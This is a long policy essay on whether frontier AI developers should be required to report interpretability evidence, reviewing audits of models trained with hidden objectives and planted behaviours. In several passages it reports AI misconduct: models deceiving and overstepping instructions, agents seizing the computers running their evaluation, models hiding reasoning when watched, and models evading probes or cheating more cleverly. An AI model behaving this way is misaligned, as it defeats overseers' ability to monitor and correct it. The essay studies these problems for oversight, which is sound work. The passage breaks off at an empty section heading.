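Suppose one company bids $10 million for a contract and another bids $11 million with a system that is easier to interpret. The agency adds $2 million to the first bid for the risk of relying on an opaque system and $0.5 million to the second. The totals are $12 million and $11.5 million, so the second company wins. If the second system were just as opaque as the first, the agency would add $2 million to each bid and the first company would win.

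With a procurement preference, the agency always ends up with a system, and the losing developer can still sell its model to everyone else. A model that fails a release condition reaches no customers, and if every model fails, there is nothing to buy. A release condition therefore needs a defensible minimum, while a rough ranking is enough for a preference. Even that ranking is not available yet. The memo concedes that defining one is "currently challenging" and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could start developing metrics.

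### Would any current model pass?

The most serious problem with a release condition is that nobody can say how much understanding is enough. Hubinger wrote in 2023 that it was not clear anyone had yet understood a model well enough to catch its dangerous failures. The tools were still inadequate in July 2026, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. It mentions interpretations that assume the wrong structure and probes that models learn to evade. Even the metrics that Barez and colleagues propose have no established pass mark.

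A strict threshold set today might block every frontier model, while a vague one could let developers pass with the explanation theatre that Sengupta and colleagues fear. Waiting for methods that reliably explain model internals might take five to ten years, according to an estimate from Amodei's 2025 essay cited in the Federation of American Scientists' memo. The memo also cites other forecasts that AI could reach human-level general capability as early as 2027.

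Hubinger's proposal contains a partial reply, since weaker models would face weaker requirements. That would protect most developers, but it would do little to help developers of frontier models, which would face the strictest requirements and are probably also the hardest to understand.

Supporters can also accept that some models would be blocked. Hubinger hoped that a standard would direct a huge amount of effort towards understanding, and he argued that deploying powerful systems without understanding them is far from normal in other industries. This is somewhat overstated, as doctors have prescribed lithium for decades on clinical evidence, without an agreed account of how it works. Still, developers can survive holding a model back. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and overstepped its instructions.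 But those findings concerned behaviour, and a company may find it much harder to withhold a well-behaved model on the grounds that nobody can explain it.

Hubinger's most practical fallback is to require developers to explain, after the fact, exactly why each failure occurred. He suggested this might be enough if AI progress is slow enough. Even this requirement would be hard to meet. Anthropic could explain Opus 4.6's wrong answers to the geometry problem, but it largely failed to explain from Mythos Preview's internals why some kinds of misconduct had become more frequent during training. A regulator applying the requirement strictly might have held that model back.

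Developers could attempt such explanations now, without waiting for a general measure of understanding. But the requirement would apply only to failures that somebody noticed. A model with a concealed aim might show no noticeable failures until it was too late to correct it, and Hubinger expects that some failures will eventually be unrecoverable.

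## The case against requiring evidence from model internals

Some of the best arguments against requiring evidence from model internals come from people who want more research on those internals. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability would probably never show with high confidence that an advanced model was honest. He was writing in a personal capacity about research strategy, not law. But if he is right, a compulsory report of no problems could persuade people that a dangerous model was safe.

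### False reassurance

Nanda used to accept the argument he now criticises, that developers must look inside a model to find out whether it is honest. On this view, a deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda thinks people who reason this way hold behavioural tests to a strict standard but don't apply it to interpretability. He doubts that either approach can be highly reliable for AI far more capable than people, roughly defining "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

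Nanda argues that interpretability tools miss things, and that researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to check them against. He says models seem to contain some tidy structure and also a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. He guesses that deception would be in the tidy part but can't be sure. A capable model might also learn to organise its computations in ways the tools can't read.

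Researchers can learn something by finding a mechanism for deception, but showing that a model has none is especially hard because they may simply have missed it. Nobody knows whether ruling deception out would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%. One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and so leave out any deception in the rest. Another replied that parts which make sense individually might still do something unexpected together, and doubted that anyone could understand 99.9% of a model.

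Nanda isn't very confident in this forecast, and says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers working on the problem might achieve. But lawmakers have to work with the tools that exist. If a system card states that researchers searched a model's internals for signs of deception and found none, a minister or customer could easily conclude that the model isn't deceptive, especially if the law had required the search. One commenter on the post worried about this kind of overconfidence, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

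Nanda himself provides much of the reply. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and said he wanted a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. In another part of the interview, quoted in the forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that interpretability could not guarantee that a model was not deceptive, but that he didn't think anything else could either.

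An unreliable method can still help if it fails in different cases from other methods. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text misses 30% of deceptive transcripts and a probe misses 40%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 12% (0.30 × 0.40). If the probe misses everything that the text monitor misses, the pair will still miss 30%. A useful disclosure would therefore report each method's error rate and how much their misses overlap.

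Nanda sees several uses for internal methods. Probes use little enough compute to run all the time, and can trigger a slower, more compute-intensive check when they flag something. Steering can improve behavioural tests. When a model does something strange, such as putting a vulnerability into important code, internal analysis can suggest explanations for researchers to confirm by other means.

In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained why his Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chose problems on which it could measure progress. The team's accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. The model's misalignment rate was 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's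 internal signs of being tested. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but their internal analysis showed that the perfect score on the behavioural tests was misleading.

Nanda's argument is therefore a strong objection to treating a clean scan as proof of safety, but a much weaker one to a report that gives the method's error rate and names the model on which the developer measured it. Naming the model matters because Nanda would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. Some readers will still be too reassured by such a report, because summaries tend to omit caveats, as a passage about Mythos Preview did.

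### Evidence closer to harm

Even if reports on internals misled no one, they would take up time that safety researchers and regulators could spend on evidence that bears more directly on harm, such as behavioural tests, incident reports, and records of what models do inside the companies that build them. An older post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, goes further and argues that whatever a researcher hopes to do with interpretability is probably better done without it, especially countering deceptive alignment.

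Incidents also tend to be more convincing than activations. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discusses this year's hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. People can see that this is dangerous without interpreting a model's features. One commenter on Nanda's post, who works on ways to use untrusted models safely, doubted that without behavioural evidence a developer could persuade others that it had found a deceptive model.

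Ajeya Cotra made the most developed recent argument for concrete evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September 2026. She works at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but the essay gives her own views. She thinks people are too eager to have outsiders "verify" or "audit" what companies say about losing control of AI, because those claims are mostly too vague to verify and no company covers all the important questions. She wants companies to publish far more evidence, and outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risks and find ways to test them.

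Cotra says investigators should publish enough of their evidence for outside scientists to reach their own conclusions. Competitors could then try each other's safety measures on their own models, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could take part in setting standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She admits that full openness is impossible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but didn't include the prompts or the code.

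These arguments leave room for interpretability. Cotra is asking for more evidence, and evidence from internals could be part of it. Her standard would demand more than a sentence saying that a probe found no deception, which would give outsiders nothing to assess. Companies would need to publish the test data, error counts and details of the method, so that another company could try the same probe on its own model. Cotra also finds current behavioural evidence insufficient, since it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

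The case of GPT-6 Astra also weakens the claim that developers can do without internal evidence. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator who had only the test scores and written reasoning would have been in the same position as the testers. Evidence from Astra's activations might not have established whether it was safe, but it would have given them a different kind of evidence to consider.

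*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also offers a longer-term reply, comparing AI researchers who see no need for deeper theories with epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. This is a good reason to fund interpretability research, but a weaker reason to require it of every frontier developer. The complaint about wasted effort applies mainly to a duty to carry out new analyses, since reporting on analyses that staff have already done should take much less time.

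### Burden, free speech and timing

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objects to detailed disclosure of any kind. It invests in start-ups, which it calls Little Tech, and would benefit if they faced fewer duties. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues for the firm that laws punishing inaccurate or incomplete disclosures make each disclosure expensive to prepare. A large company can give the work to its lawyers, while a start-up may not even have a general counsel and could face different rules in every US state. He expects such rules to leave fewer, larger companies in the market.

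Perault would require a short fact sheet from developers of base models, but nothing comparable from start-ups that adapt them. The sheet could list the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, where the company is based, and a link to the terms of service. Scores on well-established benchmarks might also be acceptable. Anything further would be voluntary.

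Perault's fact sheet would help people choose a product, but it contains almost nothing about severe risks. Few people would choose a chatbot by its probe's error rate, though regulators, researchers and worried employees might need that figure. Small firms also avoid much of the burden under frontier AI laws. California imposes its detailed duties only on large developers, and the short list of items it requires from smaller frontier developers is already close to Perault's.

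Perault's constitutional objection applies to companies of any size, but only in the United States. He says the government can generally require a business to disclose commercial information if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome to provide. He cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California laws, one requiring companies to assess risks to children and the other requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate content. He thinks a duty to speculate about a model's future risks would fail for the same reasons. He also says the court applied these limits even to reports that only the government sees, so putting a disclosure in a confidential annex would not exempt it.

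This is an advocate's reading of the cases. If it is right, a form that asks for methods and results would probably be easier to defend in court than a duty to argue that a model is safe. A count such as "the probe missed 2 of 20 deceptive transcripts" is a factual statement, even if someone could dispute which transcripts were deceptive, while a judgement such as "the model has no concealed aims" is much closer to an opinion.

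Mandatory detail also goes out of date. Amodei worried that a statute would name methods that researchers soon replace, but findings can become outdated too. A reader commented on Nanda's post that if models keep learning after release, what researchers found inside them may stop being true. The reply was that this would take a great deal of further training, and that a developer doing that much could afford to repeat the analysis. The developer may be able to afford it, but the public would still be reading about an earlier version of the model unless the law also required an updated disclosure.

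The deadline for a disclosure affects its quality. California and New York both tie their main public report to a model's release, a complicated process that companies usually rush. If a report on internals can delay the release, staff will finish it on time even if they have to do it badly, and safety researchers will drop more useful work to help. They would probably skip checks such as retraining a probe several times or repeating an experiment on the final version of the model.

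Disclosure at release may also come too late. Staff often use a new model inside the company before customers get it, and during that time the model could sabotage research or someone could steal its weights. Tying disclosure to release encourages people to think that the danger begins at release.

A regulator could instead require a report every quarter, as New York plans to do for its confidential summaries, or within a month of a model's release. Staff would have more time, and the reports could cover models that a company only uses internally. But people would use a new model for weeks with only the findings about the previous one to rely on. Those findings are a reasonable guide if models change gradually, though the suppression results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 suggest that they don't always.

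### Measures that become targets

A developer that has to publish a measure has a reason to improve the number whether or not the model gets safer. Google DeepMind warns its researchers about this problem. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model stating that it should lie, could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A company that wanted an impressive system card would have little reason to look for a harder benchmark.

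Developers could also report only their best result. Suppose a company builds ten probes, each of which would detect 70% of deceptive transcripts in general, and tests them all on the same 20 deceptive transcripts. Each probe will catch 14 on average, but if their misses are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will catch 17 or more. The company can then truthfully report a probe that caught at least 85%, although it is no better than the rest.

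Amodei's warning that a developer may train its model to pass an internal test also applies here. Christiano reports that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

Two rules would reduce these incentives. The first would require testing the method on data that the developer has never seen, held by a regulator or an outside evaluator. On 20 new transcripts, the company's chosen probe would catch about 14 on average, and its apparent advantage would disappear. Google DeepMind similarly advises its researchers to ask what happens when they test on a different distribution of data. The second rule is the common template's requirement to list failed analyses. A reader who knows that the company tried ten probes will be less impressed by the best of them.

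Neither rule fully solves the problem. The held-out data has to resemble real use, and the evaluator must replace it regularly because developers learn something from every score they receive. A duty to publish failures could discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company that runs no analyses has no failures to report. A common template discourages this a little by making such a company state publicly that it ran none. If that isn't enough, the law would have to require some analysis, which would raise the objections about cost and wasted effort again.

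### Reports and pass marks

These objections are stronger against a pass mark, meaning a result that a model must achieve before release, than against a duty to report. A pass mark makes false reassurance much more dangerous because failing to find a problem becomes permission to release the model. It also gives developers the strongest reason to improve the result by any means available, since release depends on it. A regulator can schedule a report for a quieter time for the company, but a pass mark requires testing before release.

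Perault's objections apply to any compulsory disclosure that goes much beyond his fact sheet. Exempting small firms and asking only factual questions would reduce these objections but not remove them. The argument about wasted effort applies only partly to disclosure, because a form that accepts "none" as an answer doesn't force every developer to do the analysis, as a pass mark would.

Someone could therefore agree with everything Nanda says about the limits of interpretability and support a law that makes developers report what they found and how often their methods fail, but oppose making release depend on the result. Accepting Perault's case would mean rejecting both the reporting law and the release condition.

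## Are findings about model internals reliable enough to report?

Even a law that requires only reports depends on those reports being informative. The most direct way to check whether findings about model internals are reliable is a planted-problem test, in which investigators look for a flaw that others trained into a model. Researchers have run several such tests since 2025. Methods that examine a model's internals find planted problems, including some that investigators miss when they only talk to the model, but their success depends heavily on how the problem was trained in.

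### A hidden motive in one model

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these tests in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Amodei's essay appears to describe the same test. Their model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Reward models have quirks, and a model can exploit them to get high scores for worse answers.

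*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how trainers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the motive. They first added invented documents to its training text about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Investigators therefore had to find both the odd habits and the motive behind them.

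*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the model found what was wrong with it. Amodei says some teams used interpretability tools productively, but the result is weaker evidence for those tools than it appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in the earlier audits of this model depended crucially on access to its training data, and anyone who can search that data can find the Oxford paper without examining the model's activations.

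Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was mostly an elaborate way of searching for those incriminating documents.

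They tried a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, which also produced some of the activation descriptions in Anthropic's recent audits. It consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

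FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 1 means the rebuilt activation matches the original exactly, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a fair amount of what the activations contain.

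Agents that could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations found the motive without any training data. Anthropic had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that called this a known reward-model bias. SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help. They produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive.

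However, when the agents could search the text from the first stage of training, plain search worked well and the new tool added nothing. The tool also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. The verbaliser started out as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented documents. Anthropic staff also changed the grading rules to give agents credit for establishing the motive from internals, because they thought the older rules gave too little credit for such evidence. The change is sensible, but it favours the tool they were testing.

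### Fourteen planted behaviours in fifty-six models

A result from one model could easily be a fluke of its training. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

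The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. It ran 16 times on each target model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that has the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
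| A helper model that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that forces many different openings on the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Among the internal tools, activation oracles and a form of steering derived from confessions did best, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often produced false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted time on them.

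A few real successes don't show up in the averages. One behaviour was a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the bias in 1 run out of 16 by chatting, in 8 with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the purely behavioural tools found it in 15.

Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. On the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Someone who already knew about the cheating would have seen the connection at once. This is a reason to be wary when a developer discovers a problem and then reports that the signs were visible in the activations.

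The comparison may be somewhat unfair to internal methods. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from the same 50 generic prompts, while the helper models wrote new prompts for each investigation. A bias that appears only when a model discusses legislation may leave few traces when it answers a generic question. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that more capable agents might need less help to use a tool well.

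### When internal access adds something

*Pando* (2026) tests how much internal access adds beyond better questioning. An internal tool adds little if it reveals behaviour that the model would have disclosed to anyone who asked properly. The experiments therefore vary whether the model explains its decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all, and give every method the same number of queries. When the explanations were faithful, prompting the model did at least as well as every internal method. Internal access helped only when the method isolated the features the decision depended on.

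Supporters of internal evidence would hope for this pattern, since such evidence is unnecessary when a model explains itself honestly. The pattern also means that a developer who tests an internal method on a candid model learns very little about how useful the method would be on a deceptive one.

Internal methods did much better in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), which tested them on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow material such as bad medical advice. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles scored within half a grade point of each other on average, and a simpler method that needs no training of its own did slightly better than both. The autoencoders scored well above an agent without access to the models' internals.

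One likely reason for the contrast with *AuditBench* is that the October methods examine how fine-tuning changed a model's activations. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of what a model represents, so comparing the model before and after helps identify the planted problem. A frontier developer can also compare a model with earlier checkpoints, but those differences reflect months of training on many subjects.

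Auditors can also use a model's weights without interpreting its activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of further training on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. This would be very useful if it held up, but so far the evidence comes from controlled settings, and the method still needs to be compared with other ways of auditing.

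### Whether a second run finds the same features

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical safety tasks. The two audits above had similar results for SAEs, though neither compared them with probes. Auditors need to know what they are looking for to train a probe but not to use an SAE, so it matters whether the features SAEs find are reliable.

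In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Each SAE feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activation. For each type of direction, they matched every feature to its closest counterpart in another SAE and scored the similarity, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. They counted a feature as shared if both directions gave the same counterpart and both scored at least 0.7.

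On Pythia 160M, a very small model, two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, they shared 30%. Training more dictionaries increased the overlap slowly. With nine dictionaries on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so each run had missed real features that another run found.

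Agreement from run to run also depends on the type of SAE. It was higher for older designs, and some earlier studies found over 90% agreement with smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that its features are not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

Later work makes this less alarming. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match:

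reappearance rate = dictionaries with a match / 95

The average was about 75%. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared mattered less, since removing them barely affected how well the SAE reproduced the activations, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they were active. Many of these features responded to word fragments or punctuation. They also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region into different features.

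A developer could therefore report a feature's reappearance rate under "stability" in the common template. However, in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and frontier models need very large ones. Unstable features also tend to be rarely active. Most of them may be trivial, but a feature for an unusual kind of deception would also be rarely active, so it could be unstable too.

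### From constructed examples to natural ones

Suppose a probe correctly classifies 99% of a set of statements, half of which are lies that researchers instructed the model to tell. The probe may be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the falsehood, in which case it could miss a model that deceives its developer without being instructed to.

Testing the probe on natural deception would settle the matter, but natural cases are hard to collect. If one transcript in 100,000 is deceptive, people would have to read about two million to find 20 cases, and recognise the deception each time. Reading only the transcripts that the probe flags would be much quicker, but readers would not find the deception it misses.

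*AuditBench* shows that the measured benefit of internal tools can depend heavily on how a model was trained, even when the behaviour stays the same. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points. On models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, success across all tools averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer that tested its tools only on the easier models would have reported a benefit that did not hold on the harder ones.

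Nobody knows which of these models a naturally deceptive one would resemble. Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses planted behaviours to evaluate interpretability tools and acknowledges that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit would carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

Verbalisers, tools that describe activations in words, may produce only guesses based on the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a good test of this. Researchers fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". Verbalisers trained on the original models produced the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. All three copies of a model received the same user message, so a tool that merely rephrased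 the message could not have produced a different word for each copy.

However, verbalisers do invent claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, Anthropic's version named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which did not fall during training. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring positions. This research covers only claims about the input, which people can check, so it can't show how often the tool is wrong about what the model is thinking.

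For evaluation awareness, there is no known right answer to check the verbaliser's readings against, so the researchers used a partial substitute. They changed things that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less likely to regard a situation as a test, and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. The readings were higher on most evaluations than on programming sessions by Anthropic's staff, where the verbaliser flagged 2 of 50. They rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. When the researchers rewrote 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the readings stayed the same or fell, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

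This is decent evidence that the tool tracks something real. It supports comparisons, such as a statement that one test is less convincing to the model than another, but not absolute figures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This would presumably be less complete than the full scan, which he expected to take five to ten years to achieve.

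Some of the most interesting recent progress comes from Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. They introduce the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, which often produces nonsense in earlier layers. The new lens first works out how a small change at a middle layer affects the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

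J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(middle activation)

Multiplying an activation from a middle layer by *J* converts it into the final layer's representation, which the model's output step then turns into a ranked list of words. The activation makes the model more likely to say these words, now or later, in a typical context. Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general tendency to talk about a concept from how it uses that concept in one particular sentence.

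The lens picked up "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In some alignment tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious tendencies that the model had not otherwise shown.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures these representations only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. It is also designed to read only a minority of a model's features, and a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences when researchers suppress those features. The lens is therefore better suited to finding a deliberate plan than a harmful habit that needs no deliberation.

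None of this shows that the target is close. The lens's successes on the two misbehaving models are striking, but they don't give a detection rate, and the researchers knew what the models had been trained to do. *AuditBench* does report detection rates, and its best tool, which found 58% of planted behaviours, did not use model internals. Those results date from February 2026 and used a small investigator model, so today's best combination would probably do better. But nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real frontier model, so it is impossible to measure whether a tool finds "most model problems".

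### Which claims the evidence supports

Claims that a broad concept is present in a model's activations are the best supported, because researchers can check them with several methods and test them on new data. More specific claims are weaker, because an individual SAE feature may not reappear in a second training run and the details in a verbaliser's output are often wrong.

Some interventions give good evidence that a representation affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a line of code in its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description of one activation, converted the edited text back into an activation and steered the model with the difference. This made the model give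 odd numbers more often than random steering did. A similar edit to make the model rhyme a line of verse with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" worked only about half the time, so a description can correctly identify a cause without letting researchers control the behaviour precisely.

Claims to have found a particular problem can be very strong, because researchers can check them by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser's output suggested that the model had inferred, on weak evidence, that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers looked for a cause and found faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language. After that, the finding no longer depended on the verbaliser. Such successes don't show how many other problems the tool missed.

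As Nanda argued, the hardest claim to support is that a model has no problem, and the audits include cases where a tool missed something that was there. For the model with the hidden motive, a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned reward-model bias in its descriptions. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual habits but not the bias. In a test that tempts Opus 4.6 to commit blackmail, the verbaliser detected less awareness of testing than the model had openly written, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each very long response.

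In both cases the researchers could recognise the miss because they either knew that someone had planted the motive or had the model's own text to check against. They would have neither for a concealed problem that arose naturally, so they could not tell from a clean result whether the model was safe or the tool was reading the wrong layer.

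## Can reports from different developers be compared?

Two developers could each report that their probe detects 90% of deception, even though one counted only false statements and the other also counted misleading omissions. The invented probe in the template example detected 18 of 20 deceptive transcripts in its main test but only 14 of 40 deceptions by omission. A developer that pooled the two sets would report 32 out of 60, or 53%, for the same probe.

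Detection rates also depend on the cut-off. A probe gives each transcript a score, and its developer decides how high the score must be to count as a detection. With a lower cut-off, the probe catches more deception but raises more false alarms. A detection rate of 90% is impressive if the probe flags 1% of honest transcripts, but much less so if it flags 20%.

### Differences between models and dictionaries

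Developers could agree on definitions and cut-offs, but their models would still differ. Two networks can represent the same features but spread them differently across their activations, so the 500th number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the 500th in another's. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows mathematically that standard similarity measures then understate how much the two networks have in common. In its experiments, training an SAE on each network's activations restored the agreement. Another approach is to train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once. Both methods require activations from both models, which rival developers keep private.

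Layers don't correspond neatly across models either. Barez and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The useful range could differ in a model with another architecture, so requiring every developer to examine the middle layer would not guarantee equivalent readings.

The number of features a developer has found is an especially poor basis for comparison, because the developer chooses the size of the dictionary before training it. A larger dictionary may split a vague feature for "bank" into useful ones for investment banks and river banks, or it may just add duplicates. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the features can be almost permanently inactive.

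Dictionaries of the same size can differ greatly in what they recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Two SAE designs with 3,200 features each accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations but closely matched only three of the directions. Another design recovered 99.9% of them. A report that gave only the number of features would have made all three look equally good.

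### How one tool can earn two scores

Loss recovery looks like a better candidate for comparison because it measures how well a tool preserves what the model does. Researchers first measure the model's loss on ordinary text, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. They then replace the activations at one point in the model with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the loss again. Finally, they replace the activations with something uninformative, such as zeros, to get an ablated baseline. Loss recovery is the share of the lost performance that the reconstructions restore:

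Loss recovery = (ablated loss − reconstructed loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than the baseline scores 0. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the reconstructed loss is 2.2. The score then depends on the baseline:

- if the ablated loss is 10, recovery is (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0) = 0.975;
- if the ablated loss is 3, recovery is (3 − 2.2) / (3 − 2.0) = 0.80.

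Both scores describe the same tool, which degrades the model's predictions by the same amount in each case. In practice, researchers use different baselines. The 2024 paper *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses zeros, while other researchers argue for the average activation. Shi and colleagues warn that scores calculated with different baselines are not comparable.

Agreeing on a baseline would not make all scores comparable. Zeroing the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, usually raises the loss far more than zeroing one attention layer. Suppose it raises the loss from 2.0 to 10, and an SAE for the residual stream brings the loss back to 2.4. Its recovery is 0.95. If zeroing the attention layer raises the loss only to 2.5, an SAE that brings it back to 2.1 scores 0.80. The residual stream SAE scores higher even though it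 adds 0.4 to the loss, four times as much as the attention SAE.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore recommends recording the raw losses as well. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the raw increase in loss as its main measure of fidelity. Reporting raw figures is better practice, but it still doesn't allow a fair comparison between companies, because loss is usually an average per token and different models divide text into different tokens.

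Loss recovery is also a poor measure of how well an SAE captures rare behaviour. Very little ordinary text would lead a model to deceive someone, so an SAE could score 0.975 while losing the part of the activations that matters for deception.

### Requiring the same method and metric

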